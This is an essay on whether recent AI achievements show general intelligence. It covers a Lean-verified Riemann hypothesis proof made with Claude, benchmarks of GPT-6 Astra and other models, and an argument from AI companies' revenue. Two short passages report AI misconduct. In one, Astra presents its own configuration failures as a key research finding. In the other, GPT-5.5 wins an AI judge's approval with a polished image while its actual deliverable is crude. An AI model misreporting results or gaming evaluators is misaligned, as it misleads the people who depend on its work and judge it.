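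A longer chain strengthens the argument but also introduces more error, so its length has to balance the two. In a toy version, a chain of m lifts limits the error in counting primes to X/m + m. If X is a trillion, a thousand lifts give a limit of about a billion, a million lifts give two million, and a billion lifts give about a billion. The best choice of m is the square root of X, which gives the square-root limit that the hypothesis requires. Choosing m is easy here because the formula is given, but in the real problem someone had to see that such an enormous chain was worth considering. Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

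He and Claude combined several techniques on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. The last entry, a day later, is "GRH", which stands for the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

### What the checkers confirmed

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. According to Understanding AI, that is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Many news outlets reported that the proof was 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge had meant that figure as a joke and has since apologised for it.

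On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's standard library of mathematics.) Andrew Sutherland at MIT kept a public log of his checks, and dozens of people compiled the files without finding an error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step against basic rules of logic.

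A correct proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement, as happened with the easier version of Erdős's Problem 124. The checkers had a good safeguard against this because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matches the Mathlib statement.

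An author can also assume what a Lean file is supposed to prove, by adding an axiom or by leaving a placeholder called "sorry" where a step is missing. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Mathlib needs only three axioms, and Sutherland found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend on only those three.

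That leaves the possibility of a bug in Lean itself. The checkers therefore exported the proof as plain data, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere, and ran it through programs written separately from Lean's kernel. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone also rebuilt the export on a computer with no network connection and got an identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

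Before the certification, James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, put the probability that the proof was correct at 98% or 99%. A higher probability is reasonable now, because an error would have to get past all these programs.

None of this helps establish who found the proof, how many attempts failed or how much computing Anthropic used. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which draws on the Washington Post, says that the amount of computing and each partner's share of the work were unclear at first. An ordinary subscriber also could not expect to get the proof by asking Claude for it. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* stresses that Alpöge describes a research collaboration and gives no procedure that the public could repeat.

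### Shorter versions and the prize

On 25 November researchers at Anthropic released a version of the proof with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. The length of the first version is therefore a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written two readable introductions, an outline of the shorter proof and a longer guide to the original.

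The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", as International Business Times reports. The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Files on a personal website don't meet the publication requirement.

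### Who did what

Alpöge writes that he had been planning for this problem since he was a student. He says that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then made technical advances in areas he doesn't fully command, such as higher-rank automorphic forms. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he writes. Hindustan Times reports that he admits in a footnote that his description of Claude's part comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

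This account warrants some caution. Anthropic benefits when people believe that Claude did the hard part, and Alpöge made the announcement a day after the company's shares began trading. He calls the timing "horrible" and says that the cynical explanation is false. On the other hand, a mathematician has a strong motive to claim the credit for himself. A proof checker can't show who did the hard part, but publishing the full record of his exchanges with Claude would settle much of that question.

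Some mathematicians emphasise the human contribution. In Știrile ProTV's *Ipoteza Riemann, rezolvată?*, Nestor Guillen of New York University said that the proof is the work of a researcher assisted by a model, and he thought it respected scientific practice more than the Navier–Stokes proof did. In a newspaper report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the researcher and the model to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

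Maynard seems to give the AI more of the credit. He said he was "super excited" to have the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Brian Conrey, a leading authority on the hypothesis, called the result the most important thing he had ever seen in mathematics. He was talking about the theorem and had not yet been able to check the proof, though people quote him to support grand claims about AI.

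Alpöge's record supports Strogatz's comparison. He was also behind the Jacobian counterexample in July, the two-thirds result in August and the work on fluids that he and Tristan Buckmaster published in September. If Claude needed little direction, its most famous results would probably come from many different people. But Alpöge also has access to models that outside mathematicians can't use, so his record doesn't show how much of his success is due to skill and how much to that access.

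There is also a little evidence about how AI does on the problem without an expert. OpenAI's agents worked on the Riemann hypothesis and the other open Millennium problems in early September, and did not prove the hypothesis. They ran on a different model and had only a few days before OpenAI moved them to Navier–Stokes, so this is a weak test. A better test would be to give Claude only the statement of the hypothesis, with no access to anything written since October, and see whether it finds a proof.

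Even if Alpöge's direction was essential, a machine might be able to replace it. Suppose he picked the right approach from 1,000 that an expert would consider plausible. By Gowers's way of measuring difficulty, that hint is equivalent to about ten yes-or-no answers. A company could instead run 1,000 groups of agents, one on each approach. This would be expensive, but OpenAI has already run 10,000 agents on one problem. This search would fail if his direction consisted of many small corrections over six weeks, because there would be far too many combinations to try.

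Claude's advantage over Alpöge was greatest outside Alpöge's speciality. Early readers found that the proof draws on a very wide range of modern number theory, and one of them, Filippo Nuccio, thought it used essentially everything from the past 50 years. Few people could work across all of that, so a model trained on the whole literature has an advantage. The same breadth should be useful in medicine or law, where a hard case can involve several specialities.

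But Lean had checked the steps that Alpöge didn't understand, so he could build on them. A lawyer whose assistant reasons beyond her knowledge has to trust the assistant or find another expert. A user may therefore be able to rely on a system well beyond their own knowledge in mathematics but not safely do so elsewhere, even if its reasoning is equally good.

### The human proof and the canary

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil said that Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had another proof. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His draft is about 900 pages and incomplete, and he says it isn't ready for submission. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate at Stanford, considers it credible, without major gaps, and completely different from Alpöge's. Other mathematicians are still working through it.

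The draft affects an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made after Alpöge's announcement. He wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had used it in a story about a machine that converts the solar system into computing material to find a proof. Naming a test in advance is good practice because it stops people from choosing whichever success happens to look impressive. But Hofstadter had also named chess in advance, and it turned out not to need general intelligence.

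The hypothesis seemed a good test because generations of brilliant people had failed to prove it, so a machine that succeeded might have to be smarter than any of them. If Masullo's proof is correct, one person could prove it with the mathematics available in 2026, so proving it is not evidence of an ability that no human has. The difference between six weeks and 12 years would still be striking, but the two times are not directly comparable, because Alpöge had thought about the problem for years beforehand and nobody has said how many copies of Claude he used.

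According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, Alexandr Wang of Meta made a stronger claim, writing that many physicists would regard developing the atomic bomb as simple homework compared with the Riemann hypothesis. This may be true of the theoretical physics, but developing the bomb also required building enormous factories to separate uranium and make plutonium, and organising the work of more than 100,000 people. Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires neither ability, so a proof is little evidence that a system has them.

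### Does a proof that nobody understands show understanding?

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. Conrad said it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found the four-page note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better first.

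Mathematicians have usually worked out an argument before seeking more certainty about it, whereas Alpöge was already certain and wanted to understand the argument. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a complicated proof that he had already worked out. They confirmed the key part by mid-2021, as reported in *Nature* and described in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also played a major role in both of September's fluid projects, so its use may be spreading.

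William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of it. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. He thought their proof was controversial mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it. Terence Tao explains the fame of the Riemann hypothesis by saying that a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection, so he too values a solution for what people would learn from it.

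Alpöge's proof was unfinished by this standard when he released it. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, expects a proof that is both correct and understood to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". A proof checker's certificate does not provide that dictionary, but it turns results that depended on the hypothesis into theorems, which is valuable even if nobody reads the proof.

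Someone judging Claude's ability can accept all this and reply that a correct proof is enough. The problem had been open for 167 years, and being hard to read doesn't make a proof easier to find. That is a good reply to anyone who says the model can't do advanced mathematics. It doesn't settle whether the model understands the mathematics, because a long search can also reach a correct proof if a checker keeps rejecting the bad steps. EQP solved the Robbins problem in roughly this way, and it could not have answered questions about its proof.

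A person who understands a proof can usually explain it, shorten it and say where else its ideas would work. Mathematicians could test Claude on each of these. They could compare the summary Claude wrote for Alpöge with Rubinstein's guide and count the mistakes. The 76,000-line version would be good evidence of understanding if Claude found the simplifications itself, and weaker evidence if Anthropic's researchers did. Alpöge expects the method to extend to wider families of L-functions "with more time". If Claude made that extension without his help, it would be hard to argue that it had found the first proof by luck.

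Keating wants to know whether the AI developed any new concepts. He says that when researchers analyzed OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to combine. His first impression is that the Riemann proof works quite differently. Tao's preliminary reading is that it appears to use the full power of modern developments in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large areas of existing theory. If that holds up, the proof mainly connects existing knowledge in a new way. That would meet Tao's description of what a solution should require, but it would leave open whether a model can create an important concept.

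### VP and VNP

Claims of a proof that VP and VNP are different also appeared in late November. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced these two classes of polynomials in 1979, and the question of whether they differ is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Roughly, VP contains polynomials that a computer can calculate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, while VNP also contains some that seem to need far more. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, the determinant takes a few thousand steps, but the best known general methods for the permanent take millions. Separating VP from VNP would prove that no method can make the permanent manageable as tables grow.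 How much the claims add to the evidence about AI depends on whether the proofs pass the kind of checks that Alpöge's did, and on how much of the work a model did.

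## What current models do outside mathematics

A model's work in other fields is more direct evidence of generality than any theorem. But the models behind the two most famous proofs were not public. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model for Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a reasonable substitute because it is very good at mathematics and several organisations have tried it on other work.

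*Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks Astra probably marks the arrival of AGI, which the company's charter defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The title comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who ended the press briefing with those words.

### Astra's results

The first five results below come from Astra's launch in September, and the last two from October and November.

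| Test | Conditions | Astra's score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Version 2, run by OpenAI | 97.6% | None given |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | Standard harness | 62.7% | People can solve every game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Harness with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | People can solve every game |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | Offline tasks, partial credit | 72.6% | None given |
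| OpenScore String Quartets (reading printed music) | Run by OpenAI | 0.84 out of 1 | None given |
| Epoch AI's own office work | October | 65% of requirements | 100% is acceptable work by an employee |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | Ranking of 10 November | 20.8% | Work that a freelancer delivered |

These percentages measure different things. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check, and Astra solved nearly all of them. OSWorld 2.0 gives credit for partly finished tasks, so a model that completed seven of every ten steps in each task could score about 70% without finishing any. The music test measures perception by having a model read printed sheet music and transcribe it into a computer-readable format. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 0.19 on that test.

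The best model at mathematics is not always the best at other academic subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored almost ten points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, but about eight points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the kind of test Chollet asked for in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he helped start, built it as a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public. It also counts actions, because a player who needs fewer has learned the game from less experience.

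Measured by the number of actions it took, Astra learned faster than people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could win. Astra's low action count is better evidence of generality than another theorem would be, because Astra could not have achieved it by trying thousands of moves. But the count excludes any practice on similar games during training, which Chollet's definition would include.

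The score depends heavily on the harness. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model wrote. OpenAI's features keep the reasoning from one action to the next and condense it when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with these features even when its reasoning was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

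The argument about harnesses began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the lack of these same features. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that standard conditions keep comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize is right when the goal is to compare models. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is a very large improvement. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness.

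OpenAI has the better argument about how to compare Astra with people. Hints in the harness about the games would make the result worthless, but general-purpose memory provides none, and the human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to win in the standard harness, where it must decide for itself what to write down. The 37-point gap suggests that Astra is much better at working out an unfamiliar situation than at recording what it will need later. That could be a serious weakness in a job that lasts months, because no harness can keep every thought for that long.

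ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, so in that respect they are more like mathematics than like most paid work.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built a test, the Remote Labor Index, from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on the platform Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

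An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The projects exclude physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client, and jobs whose results take a long time to judge.

The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in the November ranking. Astra came third, the equivalent of one project behind Claude Opus 5.5. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the test with the data company Scale AI, says that the best score doubles every three months. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% fits that rate, at about four doublings in 13 months, but the score can double only once more without passing 100%.

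Better harnesses account for part of the rise. The first agents had one hour for each project (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts. The models improved too. In the July round, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, although it also had a larger budget because its tokens cost more.

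No automatic check for this kind of work is as good as Lean is for proofs. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would. Its developers adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed it on 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. A model trained with rewards from such a judge could learn to produce more pictures like that one.

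The results also weaken Alexander Wei's argument that a model that can reason for as long as an Olympiad problem takes might also reason for that long in other subjects. Models did no worse on these projects when the work had taken a freelancer longer. In July, they still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished hours' worth of coding or digital art in minutes.

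### GDPval

Models look much better on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts devised 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. For example, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment that meets international standards. Other experts compare the model's output with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

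In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. GDPval tasks mostly produce text or office documents, which suits language models, while the index's freelance projects mostly produce visual or audio work. The freelance projects also took people about four times as long on average, but length probably doesn't explain the gap in scores, given the evidence from July.

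Newer GDPval results are harder to interpret. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, a site that collects scores, lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, but it is a weak source. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra have no GDPval score. The company now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). We can't infer from that gain how often either model matches a professional.

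Even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could take over the jobs. In both tests, the model is given everything it needs and submits its work once, whereas a real employee has to find out what the client wants and respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham expect that if models score highly, people will delegate and check more work and do less of it themselves. Brockman's announcement looks plausible given the GDPval results and premature given the Remote Labor Index results, but neither test is a fair sample of all valuable work.

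### Office work and research

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. They judged the work, which included designing graphics and planning research, by the standard for employees. Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the requirements. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

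In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A person has to notice an error like that, because the report looks finished even though its conclusion is wrong.

Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first attempt. The removal is sensible, but it makes the average look worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard.

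Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, both models are older than Astra, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, this matches Epoch's experience that models do better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement.

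### Correlation across benchmarks

If a single ability were behind all these scores, we could infer a lot about a model's other scores from a theorem it proved. Scores on many benchmarks do tend to rise together, and Epoch combines them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two models with the highest values on that index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still failed to meet Epoch's employee standard.

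A statistician can calculate how much of the variation between models one common component explains. In the simplest case there are n benchmarks, and every pair has the same positive correlation r. The component then explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If each pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the common component explains 73% of the variance in scores. The other 27% comes from strengths and weaknesses it doesn't capture, which may matter a great deal to someone who needs one particular job done.

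A high share can also arise when no skill helps any other. A company might have one team that trains its models only in mathematics and another that trains them only in spreadsheets. If each team adds ten points to its own benchmark with every release, the correlation between the two scores is 1, yet closing the mathematics team would not change the spreadsheet scores. Real developers also work on many skills at once. OpenAI attributes Astra's progress at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments", so that progress need not come from whatever improved Astra's mathematics.

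Comparing models of about the same age removes much of this effect. OpenAI's tables include scores for five models from mid-2026 on both FrontierMath Tier 4 and AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists as a test of professional work. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.5, but it falls to about −0.2 without Astra, which leads both. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest mathematics score of the five but did better on AutomationBench than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Five models from two companies are far too few to settle whether the two scores are related.

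The newest models also have different strengths. Fable 5.2 passed almost twice as many freelance projects as any other model in the November ranking, which came out a week before GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed a test of legal assignments more than twice as often as Fable 5.2.

A developer could measure transfer directly by giving one of two copies of a model a lot of extra training in mathematics, then comparing the two on legal briefs or project plans. The closest evidence so far concerns robots. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. It also did better than most purpose-built systems on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. If that is right, some of what the model learned carries over to a field that Moravec thought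 especially hard for machines, though this doesn't show that the mathematics training was responsible.

### Two readings of uneven ability

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase suggests that the model's weak spots are minor, and recent gains give that view some support. The score for reading printed music rose from 0.19 to 0.84 between one OpenAI model and the next, and the highest score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months. Anyone who argues from a list of things models can't do therefore has to keep checking that it is current.

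The weak spots could also share a cause. The most likely one is that models don't learn on the job, a gap the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has emphasised. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. The models Epoch tested were bad at picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many charts in Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered one. A new designer might make the same mistake but would improve after a few corrections. One-shot tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't measure whether a model would improve in the same way.

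Developers are trying to make up for this with notes. In Codex, Astra can keep notes through a long job and search its earlier work. Its lower score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness suggests that notes are an imperfect substitute for memory, even within a single game. A better test would have a model work for one client for several months and compare its later projects with its first.

The two readings are compatible if gaps close mainly because developers notice them and train the next model to fill them. The range of tasks models can do would keep growing, but much of the learning would happen between releases and be paid for by the developer. This makes no difference under OpenAI's definition, which is based only on the work a system can do, but it matters a great deal under Chollet's, because a system that needs its makers to teach it each new skill is not very good at acquiring skills.

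## The argument from AI companies' revenue

Sales figures are a more direct measure of a model's usefulness than tests such as the Remote Labor Index, because real customers have decided what they will pay for. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used them to argue that the models of the time were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers, the people who work mainly with information, such as lawyers, programmers and analysts. His reasoning comes to three premises and a conclusion:

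1. An AI equal to human knowledge workers would be easier for a firm to take on than a new employee.
2. Firms would therefore spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
3. They spend far less.
4. So current models are not equal to human knowledge workers.

Patel defines AGI as something like a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. That is much harder than matching an educated adult on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, so low revenue is evidence mainly against AGI in Patel's sense.

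He gives several reasons for the first premise. A copy of an AI could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with other copies. Hiring a person is also risky, because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas every copy of a vetted model is the same. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's reply to people who say that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy. Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants integrate immediately, and says that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

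Patel thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains many such small tasks, which change from day to day. If the training cost $50,000 and saved the biologist two hours a week, worth $5,000 a year, it would take ten years to pay for itself. A new human assistant could learn the task from a few corrections.

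AI companies' spending gives Patel some support. The companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and he argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills at work. His argument slightly overstates the case, since teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company.

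Patel also points out that workers differ enormously in value, and that the best workers produce much of the value in knowledge work. One reason is that a single mistake can ruin a project. If ten steps all have to go right, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 90% of projects, and someone at 95% succeeds in only 60%. A machine as good as the median worker might therefore earn much less than the total wage bill suggests, which weakens the second premise for any definition of AGI based on ordinary people.

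### How far short is the revenue?

Patel wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude short, a factor of 10,000. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude for the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, combined. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would end 2025 with $20 billion in annualised revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives $9 billion for Anthropic. Both figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

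Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, values the world's knowledge work in 2025 at $40 trillion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that this is about a third of the world economy. It is also about 1,400 times $29 billion, a gap of a little over three orders of magnitude. For the gap to be four orders, knowledge work would have to be worth $290 trillion, about two and a half times the world economy.

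Patel's figure is nearly right for Anthropic alone, using the $4.59 billion in revenue it booked in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). $40 trillion is about 8,700 times as much. The $40 trillion is a generous estimate of wages, since it measures what workers produce and comes from a company with an interest in a large market. Halving it would still leave the gap for the two companies at about three orders of magnitude.

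The prospectus also allows a more recent calculation. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026) gives figures for earlier periods. Subtracting those from the annual and half-year totals fills in the remaining quarters:

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Multiplied to a full year | $40 trillion divided by that |
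|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | $5.5 billion | 7,200 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion | 4,900 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | 2,100 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | 870 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | 590 |

OpenAI is still a private company, so it has published no comparable accounts. If its revenue is about the same as Anthropic's, the two together take in roughly $136 billion a year, and the gap is a factor of about 300.

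Anthropic's revenue is an imperfect measure of useful work. Futurum Group cautions that Anthropic's accounting inflates its headline revenue compared with that of companies that deduct their partners' share of sales. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers. Both corrections are small compared with a factor of 300.

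### What the growth does to the argument

An error of a factor of ten matters more here than in a slow-growing industry, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. The third premise may therefore not stay true for long. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) reports that revenue rose by 132%, 144% and 47% in the first three quarters of 2026. At 47% a quarter, annualised revenue would pass $1 trillion in seven more quarters, in the middle of 2028. If the growth rate halved every quarter instead, annualised revenue would level off at about $105 billion. One slower quarter is not enough to choose between these paths. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), Anthropic cautions in its prospectus that the current pace may not continue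 as the market matures.

Patel's essay expected AI companies to make significant progress by 2030 on continual learning, his term for learning from experience, and models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars without automating all knowledge work. Revenue is well ahead of that schedule, but continual learning doesn't seem to be, given how little the models in Epoch's office tests gained from examples. Customers have evidently found a lot of work that doesn't require it. This weakens Patel's explanation of low revenue more than his conclusion, because even $136 billion is only about 0.3% of $40 trillion.

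Investors expect much more growth. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83, and the price rose by more than 34% on the first day of trading, which valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

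That price is about 30 times annualised revenue, but it isn't evidence that investors expect Anthropic to take over most knowledge work soon. If they expected $4 trillion a year in revenue and a quarter of that in profit, $2 trillion would be only two years' profit. They may just expect competition to take the profit away, which would also be a problem for Patel's second premise.

### Competition and prices

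Revenue is price times quantity, and the price can be far below what the work is worth. DeepSeek's cheap model, for example, did fairly well on the Olympiad problems at a small fraction of the cost of OpenAI's. According to the Tribune, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models. Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the second quarter and minus 3% in the third, the latter figure from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue is therefore close to what it spends on developing, running and selling its models, which may be much less than customers gain from them.

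Suppose AI did every knowledge worker's job for 1% of the current cost. AI companies would then earn $400 billion a year, not trillions. At that price, Anthropic's $68 billion in revenue would pay for about a sixth of the world's knowledge work. AI plainly isn't doing that much, since the effect would show in employment, but revenue alone isn't enough to rule it out.

In Patel's defence, firms would buy much more labour if it were this cheap. A company that could get an analyst's work for 1% of the salary would replace its analysts and also commission studies it could never have justified before. Spending would stay low only if firms ran out of uses for extra work, and nobody knows how soon that would happen.

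### Limited computing supply

Competition can push prices down to cost only if AI companies have enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wants to buy. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes Anthropic's third-quarter loss to $5 billion of computing that it bought at short notice. In the previous quarter, the company had made an operating profit of $974 million. Observer reports that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Commitments this large suggest that the company expects demand to exceed its present capacity.

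But if AI labour were as good as human labour and scarce, customers would bid its price up to nearly a human wage. Limited supply and low prices are therefore hard to combine as explanations of low revenue.

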